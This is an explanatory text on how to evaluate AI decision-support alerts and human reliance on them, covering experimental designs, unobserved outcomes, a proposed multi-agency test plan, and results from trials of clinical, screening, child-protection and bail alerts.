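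Suppose the 40 disagreements are of two kinds. In 14 of them, the hospital has recently changed its forms, and the analyst's first answer is right in 12 while the AI's is right in 2. In the other 26, the AI is right in 23 and the analyst in 3. The ideal reader keeps the analyst's answer for the first kind and adopts the AI's for the second, which gives 12 + 23 = 35 right answers. Adding the 55 cases that both got right brings the total to 90, which is the benchmark, R. The baseline is the score of whichever does better alone, here the AI with 80.

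The ideal reader follows the AI in 26 of the 40 disagreements, or 65%. The analyst also follows it in 26 (20 when it is right and 6 when it is wrong), so she relies on it to the right extent but in some of the wrong cases. The colleague follows it in 32, or 80%. An ideal reader who had to follow the AI 32 times would adopt its answer in all 26 cases of the second kind and 6 of the first, and would score 85.7 on average. Call this score Rₘ, and the person's actual score B. The total loss then has two parts:

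R − B = (R − Rₘ) + (Rₘ − B)

| | Analyst | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, R | 90 | 90 |
| Best score at her level of reliance, Rₘ | 90 | 85.7 |
| Actual score, B | 84 | 78 |
| Lost through the wrong level of reliance | 0 | 4.3 |
| Lost through not telling cases apart | 6 | 7.7 |

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 10 points here, to compare experiments with different scores. Separating the two losses matters because they need different remedies. Persuading the colleague to trust the AI less could recover at most 4.3 points. She has to notice which hospitals have changed their forms to recover the rest.

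This method showed that people in Gagan Bansal's experiment with law school questions followed the AI too often, as Bansal had thought, but that this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on hotel reviews by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the benchmark was barely higher than the AI's own score, so no display could have made people much better than the AI. An agency should calculate this benchmark before it pays for a test. In a third experiment, on predicting re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction lost less from relying on it too much or too little overall, but slightly more from failing to distinguish the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't.

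The benchmark can be too high if every case is different, because past data then contain only one example of each and the "ideal" reader in effect knows the answers in advance. Guo and colleagues used this version for their main results and confirmed them with a version that groups similar cases. The method also assumes that the person ends up with either their own first answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit an analyst who estimates how many patients are ill.

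### What participants need to know

It is unfair to compare a person with an ideal reader who knows more than she does. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if they gave the participant enough information to work out the best one. She needs to know her options, the possible truths, and how the researchers will score each combination of the two. She also needs the probability of each truth in the case in front of her, or the base rate and enough information about the system's errors to calculate it.

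Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to support such conclusions in at least one version of the experiment.

The instructions should tell the analyst how bad a needless warning is compared with a missed outbreak, not just ask her which alerts are real. Otherwise, she may warn about a case with a 30% chance of being real because she thinks missing an outbreak is far worse. A researcher who weighs both mistakes equally would count that as an error, even though the two disagree only about how much each mistake matters. The researcher should also score her against the best decision given what she knew, not against what happened. Carrying an umbrella is sensible when rain is likely, even if the day stays dry.

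This requirement applies to claims that people reason badly. If the agency only wants to know whether alerts lead to more correct warnings, it can compare warnings made with and without alerts, whatever the analysts believe about costs.

### Field designs

A test with past cases can't show how alerts affect decisions during a busy workday. The simplest field test compares the months before and after the agency introduces alerts, but influenza, staffing and recording rules also change over those months. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, most evaluations of hospital early-warning scores have relied on such comparisons or on simple associations. Other designs give the agency stronger evidence.

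| Design | What the agency does | What it has to assume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records alerts but shows them to nobody | Later cases will resemble these ones | It can't show how people respond |
| Randomising cases | Shows a random half of the alerts | The handling of one case doesn't affect another | The same staff handle both halves |
| Randomising people or sites | Gives alerts to randomly chosen analysts or offices | The groups don't influence each other | There are few groups, so chance matters more |
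| Staggered introduction | Switches alerts on at one office after another, in random order | All offices would otherwise have changed in the same way over time | Other changes can look like an effect of the alerts |
| Comparison around the threshold | Compares cases that score just above 3 with cases just below | The two sets differ only in the alert | The result applies only near the threshold |

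Silent running is a good first step because it is safe. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the researchers hid an AI system's output from clinicians and checked it afterwards, so it didn't affect any patient's care. Silent running reveals technical faults and shows how accurate the system is on new cases, but *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it cannot directly establish whether a system reduces workload or reporting time. Silent running also gives the agency two of its three comparisons, since the analyst works unaided while the software records what it would have flagged.

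To see how people respond to alerts, the agency can show them in a randomly chosen half of cases. This provides many comparisons quickly and keeps the analyst's skill the same in both halves. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomised whether the judge saw a computer's bail recommendation for each arrested person. They had to assume that the recommendation affected people's later behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that recommendations in earlier cases did not affect the present one. To make the second assumption more believable, they used only first arrests.

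That assumption often fails with alerts, in more than one way. Staff can carry what they learned from alerts into the control cases, where alerts are hidden. If several alerts have taught the analyst to ask about new forms, she will ask about them in the control cases too, and the measured benefit will be too small. *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare* reports a trial in which the same doctors treated both groups of patients, and therefore presents its results as a conservative estimate.

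When a trial hides alerts for control cases, staff can also take the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, as some clinicians in the Vanderbilt trial may have done. The control cases then get worse attention than they would without any software, which makes the benefit of the alerts look too large. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice* rejected randomising patients mainly for this reason.

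Limited time also distorts the result. The analyst can check 20 of her 58.5 alerts, or 34%. If the trial hides half of them, she can check 20 of about 29, or 68%. The trial would then measure how well alerts work for an analyst with twice as much time for each.

Researchers can look for signs that clinicians learn from alerts by testing whether the alerts' effect changes over time or with the number a clinician has already seen. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, which concerned patients with kidney injury, the effect did not change significantly in either case. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because such a test can easily miss a modest change. The trial's researchers had also planned a comparison with earlier patients, but the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The rate of bad outcomes was 26.8% in the control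 group and 16.8% among similar earlier patients, so a before-and-after comparison could have made even a useful alert look harmful.

Randomising analysts keeps each person's experience consistent, but colleagues still talk and cover for each other. Randomising whole offices reduces this mixing but leaves fewer independent comparisons, because cases handled in the same office resemble each other. If each group has m cases and the correlation between cases in a group is ρ, the trial needs about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many cases as one that randomises individual cases. With 100 cases per office and a correlation of only 0.05, it needs almost six times as many. *Multilevel Intervention Stepped Wedge Designs (MLI-SWDs)* notes that standard methods can still work with low to moderate spillover between groups if the sample is large.

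Staggered introduction suits an organisation that wants every office to have the alerts eventually. Offices still waiting for the alerts are compared with those that already have them. Most of the data with alerts come from later months, however, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes over time. People who work in several places are a problem here too. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a plan to introduce AI predictions in six hospital units. Nurses there spend most of their day in one unit, but doctors visit many and could carry what they learn into units that are still waiting.

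An agency can compare cases just above and just below the threshold without randomizing anything. A county that scores 3.1 triggers an alert and one that scores 2.9 doesn't, but a few admissions either way could have reversed this. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, explain that this random variation makes cases on the two sides comparable. The comparison fails if people can adjust the score to get the result they want. This concern is listed in *Can routine assessment of older people’s mental health lead to improved outcomes*, which used the method to study a rule that sent a letter to a person's doctor if their depression score was 10 or more. Nobody adjusts the analyst's scores by hand, so the method might work well for her, but it would measure only the value of her weakest alerts, of which 7% or fewer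 are real.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Organisations can often check only the decisions that went one way. If a judge releases someone without cash bail, the court finds out whether that person commits a crime, but if the judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it. An agency that looked only at releases would find cases where the judge was too lenient and miss those where the judge was too strict.

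Suppose the agency wants to predict which counties will have a serious outbreak if nobody intervenes. Once the analyst warns a county, the county intervenes, so the agency learns the answer only for counties she didn't warn. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomising which cases come with AI alerts solves much of this problem. For example, the agency could show the analyst alerts in a random half of 2,000 cases.

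| | 1,000 cases without alerts | 1,000 cases with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, serious outbreak | 60 | 35 |
| No warning, no serious outbreak | 840 | 825 |
| Warning, so nobody knows | 100 | 140 |

With alerts, the analyst missed 25 fewer outbreaks, but she also left 15 fewer harmless cases alone. Because cases were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of harmless cases. The alerts therefore led to about 15 more needless warnings and 25 fewer misses. The agency can work this out even though it doesn't know how many of the 100 or the 140 warnings were needless.

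The AI alone is harder to judge. The agency can calculate what the AI would have advised in every case, but where the analyst warned a county and the AI would not have, nobody knows what would have happened without the warning. The data therefore give only a range for how the AI's error rate compares with the analyst's, and that range may be too wide to be useful.

If no one recorded what happened, the agency can still find out. An outbreak that has already begun leaves traces in laboratory results even if no one noticed it, so the random checks recommended earlier can reveal missed outbreaks.

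### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A successful alert can look like a false alarm. Suppose the software issues 100 alerts that a hospital will run out of beds within a week, and 40 of those shortages would happen if nobody acted. The analyst warns the hospitals, which prevent 30 of the shortages by postponing operations. The records now show 10 shortages after 100 alerts, so the software's precision appears to be 10% instead of 40%. An agency that relied on these records might switch the software off, and a developer who retrained it on them would train it to treat the warning signs as harmless.

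An earlier framework by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, which Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise, divides cases into three groups. In preventable cases, the bad event happens only if nobody acts. In risky cases it happens anyway, and in safe cases it never happens. Of the hospitals' alerts, 30 concern preventable cases, 10 risky cases and 60 safe cases. Afterwards, the preventable and safe cases look the same, because neither had a shortage. Only the alerts about preventable cases are useful, but they get recorded as errors.

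The agency can estimate the 40% by recording alerts for a period without showing them to anyone, or by hiding a small random share of them, as long as the hospitals don't act on the same signs by themselves. Hiding alerts is hard to justify when a missed one could lead to deaths. Tuesday's alert is easier to check because it concerns a rise that has already happened, and issuing the alert doesn't change Monday's laboratory results.

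### A test plan for the analyst's agency

One agency with one analyst is too small for a convincing trial, so suppose twelve agencies use the same software and have one analyst each. They first agree on what counts as a real problem, how many checks are worth making to catch one, and how bad a needless warning is.

For two months, the software runs at all twelve sites without showing its alerts to analysts. A panel of epidemiologists reviews a random sample of alerts and of series without alerts, without knowing which are which. This review measures the software's precision and the analysts' unaided performance. It gives a poor estimate of how many problems the software misses, because only about one in 940 series without an alert has a problem, and a sample of 500 may contain none.

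Each analyst then judges 80 past cases, 40 alone and 40 with the software. Half of the analysts use the software on the first 40 and the other half use it on the second 40, so that if one set is easier, it doesn't favor either condition. Each set of 40 contains these cases.

| Type of case | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem with an alert | 10 | Whether she accepts a right alert |
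| Harmless case with an alert | 10 | Whether she rejects a wrong alert |
| Real problem without an alert | 5 | Whether she finds what the software missed |
| Harmless case without an alert | 15 | Whether she leaves it alone |

With all the evidence on one page and 10 minutes per case, the test takes about two working days. The agencies tell the analysts the proportions in the test, how often the software is wrong, and how they will score each mistake. In the half with the software, analysts record a first judgement so that the agencies can calculate both reliance ratios and the benchmark.

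Problems are far more common in this test than in real life, so the raw score is a poor measure of everyday performance. The agencies should calculate the analysts' success rate for each type of case, then weight those rates by the number of such cases on an ordinary day: 9 true alerts, 49.5 false alerts, 1 problem the AI missed and 940.5 harmless series without an alert. Even then, the result will probably overstate the analysts' everyday performance, because people search harder when they expect to find something.

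The live trial corrects for that. Nobody sees alerts for the first month. Then two randomly chosen agencies switch them on each month until all twelve have them. The software keeps recording silently at the agencies still waiting. The main measure is the share of real problems for which the analyst sends a correct warning within two days. The panel judges this without knowing whether she saw an alert. The agencies also count needless warnings and record which pages she opens. They record illness too, but twelve agencies won't see enough outbreaks in seven months to detect an effect on it.

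Every week, the software also plants two artificial cases for each analyst, with the safeguards described earlier.

| Artificial case | While alerts are off | While alerts are on |
|---|---|---|
| A rise caused by new forms, with normal laboratory results | She sees the rise | She sees the rise with a wrong alert |
| A real-looking outbreak in one of the 10 quiet counties she reviews each week | She sees the data | She sees the same data and no alert |

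In the first row, the difference between the columns shows how many mistakes the wrong alert adds to those the data alone would have caused. The software puts the county on her review list in both periods so that this comparison is fair. In the second row, the difference shows whether having alerts makes her search less carefully where there are no alerts. Over the seven months, each kind of case appears about 180 times with alerts off and about 180 times with them on. That is enough to detect a fall of about 15 percentage points in the share of outbreaks she finds, if analysts don't differ too much from one another.

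The agencies should write down in advance what result would make them keep the alerts. They could require that the extra problems caught, each valued at 30 checks, outweigh the added checks and needless warnings, and that analysts find nearly as many of the artificial outbreaks as before. If the alerts meet the first condition but not the second, the agencies could keep them and either lower the threshold for the quiet counties or give analysts more time to review those counties, then repeat the test in the second row of the table.

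## What trials of alerts in real work have found

Few organisations have run a test as thorough as the one planned for the twelve agencies. Researchers have studied people working with AI far more often online and in laboratories than in real workplaces. The online and laboratory results give some idea of what to expect from alerts in hospitals, courts and child protection offices.

### People, AI and both together

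*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and people with the AI's help. Because the experiments used different scoring, the results were compared using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

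People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average g of −0.23. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that means a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3. (The second comparison is slightly unfair, because researchers pick the better of the two after seeing both scores, and luck helps to decide which it is.)

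People working with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task (g = −0.54), but they did better than either alone when people were better at it (g = 0.46). One set of experiments shows this contrast well because its two tasks used the same screen and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
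| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, as the analyst does. The small gain on tasks such as writing text could be due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

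These experiments mostly used older AI, and their tasks may not resemble the way organisations use it. Two years later, the same researchers built a system of AI agents that automatically finds and combines new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

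This time, working with AI improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, in studies where the AI gave an explanation and in studies where people and AI did different parts of the task. Those studies also differed in other ways, so neither feature is necessarily the cause. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

An agency that can't let software warn counties by itself should care most about whether people do better with the software than without it, and both analyses found that they did. But a higher score in an experiment may not lead to better outcomes at work.

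### A kidney alert in six hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms at first, and hospitals record fewer than half of the cases, so an alert seems an obvious remedy. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested one on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals.

For a random half of the patients, a window appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. It reported the kidney injury, offered to add it to the patient's list of problems, and linked to a set of tests. It did not recommend any treatment. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts without showing them.

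| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded the kidney injury | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Staff ordered a fluid drip within a day | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Patient saw a kidney specialist | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Injury worsened, or patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |

Staff noticed the alert and did slightly more, but patients did no better overall. In the two non-teaching hospitals, patients with alerts seem to have done worse. There, 15.6% of patients with alerts (59) died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without (33).

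Wilson and colleagues found that the deaths weren't explained by the extra fluids, the drugs patients received, the type of staff who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts. The control group's death rate wasn't unusually low either, since 8.6% of similar patients at these hospitals had also died in the two years before the trial. They suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may also have better safeguards against mistakes such as a wrong dose.

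The difference in deaths could still be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. If the alert made no difference, a gap this large would appear in one particular pair of hospitals about 0.3% of the time. But six hospitals can be paired in 15 ways, and the gap would appear in at least one of those pairs up to about 4.5% of the time. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis. It is still a good reason not to assume that an alert is harmless just because it only gives information. That assumption allowed the trial to go ahead without patients' consent.

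*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. The alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, although fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse. The alerts were also associated with more dialysis, which could mean better care or unnecessary treatment.

Results seem to depend on the type of study. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 7 of 10 non-randomised studies of kidney alerts reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm.

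Wilson later led a trial of a more specific alert, for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Zoler reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that doctors stopped more of these drugs, but outcomes improved only in a subgroup of patients. Alerting doctors to something they can change may be better than announcing a diagnosis, though no trial has compared the two alerts on the same patients.

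### When the staff's response decides the groups

One of the best-known favourable results for an alert comes from TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and identified 6,877 with sepsis before they had received antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, after adjustment for how ill patients were.

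Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it compares faster and slower responses and can't show what would have happened without the software. Patients were also grouped by how quickly clinicians responded, rather than being assigned to a group beforehand. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, and 10% of them die. The other half have several illnesses that make sepsis hard to recognise, and 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the others.

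Of the 600 patients with prompt confirmation, 80 die (13.3%). Of the other 400, 70 die (17.5%). The death rates differ by 4.2 percentage points even though confirming an alert has no effect on anyone in this example. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but hospital records don't contain everything that makes a case puzzling. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look most likely to die.

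A 2026 study of alerts for cardiac arrest has the same weakness. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* looked at 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. It compared the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31).

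Timing may explain part of this difference. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come to look, would presumably count as not reassessed. If 8 of the 31 were such cases, excluding them would lower that group's rate to about 1.5%.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments measured anything beyond the model's accuracy, and only one of those three was randomised.

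That trial took place in a Thai hospital. With the alert, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Many patients were evidently waiting close to an hour, so slightly faster treatment brought a fair number of them within the limit.

A trial with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland found a larger time saving. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested a flag in the patient's record together with an automatic message to the department's pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The software was Epic's sepsis model, whose first version did so badly in Michigan, so a weak model may still help if its message reaches someone who can act on it at once.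 The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the flag and how much from alerting the pharmacist.

A much larger trial, published by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues in 2025, reported fewer deaths with a sepsis alert. Forty-five wards in five Saudi hospitals switched on the alert one group at a time, in random order. It used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, with a plausible range of 7% to 23%. Staff also ordered more blood tests and fluids. But emergency calls for cardiac arrest and new kidney dialysis also became more common, which is hard to explain if patients were simply healthier.

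The Saudi trial ran from 2019 to 2021. The pandemic began while wards were switching over, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for it.

Other evidence is mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, includes one randomised trial that found shorter stays and lower mortality with sepsis monitoring, and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. In a study of a different warning system, deaths fell after the system was introduced, but the benefit became uncertain when the researchers compared the wards using it with other wards.

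*Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups to compare deaths before and after sepsis screening tools came in. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards, but after adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced such tools.

### Alerts that a patient is getting worse

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports on four wards at Stanford Hospital. Epic's software calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and when the score reached 65, it alerted the nurse and the doctor. The alert prompted them to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes, but it didn't require any particular treatment.

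Robert Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just above the alert threshold of 65 with those just below it. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a cardiac arrest, went to intensive care or needed the hospital's emergency response team. The plausible range was 0.8 to 20.1 points, but it included zero when the researchers used patients further from the threshold. The same comparison from before the alerts began showed no such fall, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the fall. The researchers detected no change in deaths.

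However, two of the three events depend partly on staff decisions. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may see no need to call the emergency team, so calls might fall because staff are better informed as well as because patients are healthier.

Sarah Rossetti and colleagues tested an alert in a randomised trial, published in 2025, that covered 74 hospital units and more than 60,000 hospital stays. Their software estimated each patient's risk from how nurses were recording their work, because a worried nurse tends to check a patient more often. It showed the risk as green, yellow or red beside the patient's name, and clinicians could click for more detail. The risk of death was about 36% lower in units with the display, while unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common. Sending patients to intensive care sooner may have saved some of them, so an agency can't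 tell whether an alert works from the number of escalations alone.

An effect of that size from a coloured mark would be remarkable, and another trial should replicate it before hospitals count on it. The result still suggests that a passive display can work. The colour gave staff information about patients they were already following, whereas the passive text in the Vanderbilt trial concerned a risk that the clinic did not routinely check.

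A simple message can also help when it reaches the right doctor. In 2024 Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Taiwan with almost 16,000 patients. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram and, in the alert group, warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most of the difference came from patients whom the software rated as high risk, as we would expect if the warnings caused it.

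Results for other ward systems are less consistent. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* counted 12 studies that measured deaths, of which 5 found better survival and 7 found no significant change. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, and many of the seven may have been too small to detect a difference.

### AI in breast and bowel screening

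The largest randomised trial on imaging is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those rated 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists saw the rating, and the software marked suspicious areas on images rated 8 or higher.

Sánchez brings together the trial's three sets of results, including the final ones.

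| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms, and cut the number of readings by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are an important check, because they include those the radiologists missed. Their number did not rise, even though only one radiologist read most women's images.

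Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number that appeared between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Even at the favourable end of the plausible range, the fall was about 0.6. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so its results can't settle this.

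The small reading experiment described earlier found that radiologists missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing. MASAI doesn't rule out this danger, because it counts all cancers together. Radiologists may have missed some cancers because they trusted a low rating, while finding a larger number because of a high rating or a mark.

MASAI also can't show which part of the new arrangement helped. The AI's rating determined how many radiologists looked at each mammogram, and the radiologists also saw the rating and the AI's marks. Using the rating only to assign radiologists might have worked better or worse.

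A German programme used a warning that was closer to an alert. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 that the software prompted radiologists to look again when they had judged a mammogram normal but it had rated the image highly suspicious. Warnings appeared in 3,959 examinations, about 1.5% of those read with AI. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them and eventually diagnosed 204 cancers as a result, so about 5% of all warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. A second radiologist also read every image and might have caught some of these cancers. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. Still, the results show that experts will sometimes change a judgement they have just recorded, even when most warnings are false.

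Sánchez also cites two trials of the kind of software used in the Polish colonoscopy study. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058. The gain in the first trial was mainly in small adenomas. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer. Marks on a mammogram or a video are quick to check because the doctor is already looking at the right picture, whereas the kidney alert gave doctors nothing comparable to look at.

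### Child protection and bail

Outside medicine, some of the most useful evidence comes from decisions about families and arrested people. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised experiment in an American county where child protection workers discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect and choose which to investigate. For some reports, the workers also saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records.

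In a 2022 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills reported that access to the score reduced the number of children going to hospital with injuries by 32%. Access also narrowed the gap between Black and white children in how often the agency became involved with them.

With the score, the workers investigated somewhat more of the low-scoring children and fewer of the high-scoring ones than they did without it, so they did not achieve this result by obeying the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score changed what they talked about, letting them concentrate on facts it did not cover. An agency that judged the tool by how often workers agreed with it would have called it a failure. Serious injuries are rare, so the 32% is probably imprecise, and another county should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

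The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found much less. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the person would miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. The judge also saw a flag for the risk of violent crime and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. In the other cases, the judge had only the usual papers.

In 2023 Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. They found hints that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the software rated as risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues later found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made the decisions worse.

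Laboratory experiments suggest there should have been a gain here, since the judge was better than the AI. There may have been none because the scores relied mostly on age, charges and criminal history, which the judge could already see. The child protection score, by contrast, drew on records that workers would have needed a long time to read. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in the decision, the people and the outcome.

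### What the trials varied

Nearly all of these studies compared an alert with no alert. What came with the alert differed a good deal.

| Setting | What people saw | What else changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | A window with no treatment advice | A link to tests | Silent alerts |
| Sepsis in Cleveland | A flag in the record | A message to the pharmacist | Usual care |
| Deterioration at Stanford | An alert with instructions to meet | A meeting and checklist | Patients just below the threshold |
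| Breast screening in Sweden | A rating and marks | One radiologist for most images | Two radiologists, no AI |
| Child protection | A score from 1 to 20 | Little | The same kind of discussion without a score |
| Bail | Scores and a recommendation | Little | The usual papers |

In the programmes with the most support around the alert, the alert's effect can't be separated from the effect of that support. At 19 hospitals in northern California, nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts before contacting the ward, and fewer patients died than at hospitals still waiting for the programme. Having nurses regularly review a list of sick patients might have helped even without the software.

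A hospital could separate the effect of an alert from that of a daily meeting about the sickest patients by dividing its wards into four groups, which would have the alert, the meeting, both or neither. Comparing the wards that have only the alert with those that have neither would show the effect of the alert alone. Comparing the wards that have both with those that have only the meeting would show what the alert adds to the meeting. This design needs more wards than an ordinary trial because each comparison uses only half of them.

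*Development to implementation to evaluation* describes a simpler trial of a recommendation. Software identifies patients with a particular form of sepsis. For a randomly chosen group of them, an alert prompts the doctor to switch from one kind of intravenous fluid to another. Because the alert recommends one specific change, the researchers can check directly whether doctors made it and whether more patients survived. But the comparison group gets no alert, so the trial won't show whether different wording would work better.

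The Vanderbilt trial is the main workplace trial of how to present an alert. It randomised whether the same alert interrupted the clinician. Researchers have hardly tested other presentation choices this way in real workplaces, so an agency deciding whether to show a level or a percentage, or whether to ask for the analyst's view first, has to rely on experiments with loan files, meals and chess.

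Comparing results across trials is a poor way to learn why some alerts help and others don't. The alerts that seem to have helped usually reached someone who could act soon, concerned a problem with a known treatment, or marked something quick to check. But the kidney alert also reached people who could act, and some doctors did act, yet patients didn't benefit. Kidney injury in general has no reliable treatment, so recognizing it earlier was less likely to help than recognizing sepsis earlier, because antibiotics work against sepsis.

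### Analysts outside hospitals

Randomised evidence is scarcest for people like the analyst. Researchers have seldom tested security alerts in working security centres, and the studies of Delphi's reviewers and Britain's crime analysts did not establish whether the tools led to better final decisions. Banks see enough suspicious payments to run trials easily, but they have reasons not to publish what their systems miss. Intelligence agencies have few cases similar enough to compare, and they often never learn the truth about them.

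The hospital results apply only partly to public health. A doctor who accepts a sepsis alert can order antibiotics within minutes, whereas the analyst sends a warning whose value depends on what the county does next. Her work is closer to the child protection workers' discussions, since she too has to combine a number based on records with facts that weren't in the software's data. Their experience is a reason to test whether an alert leads her to examine better evidence, even if she then agrees with the alert less often.
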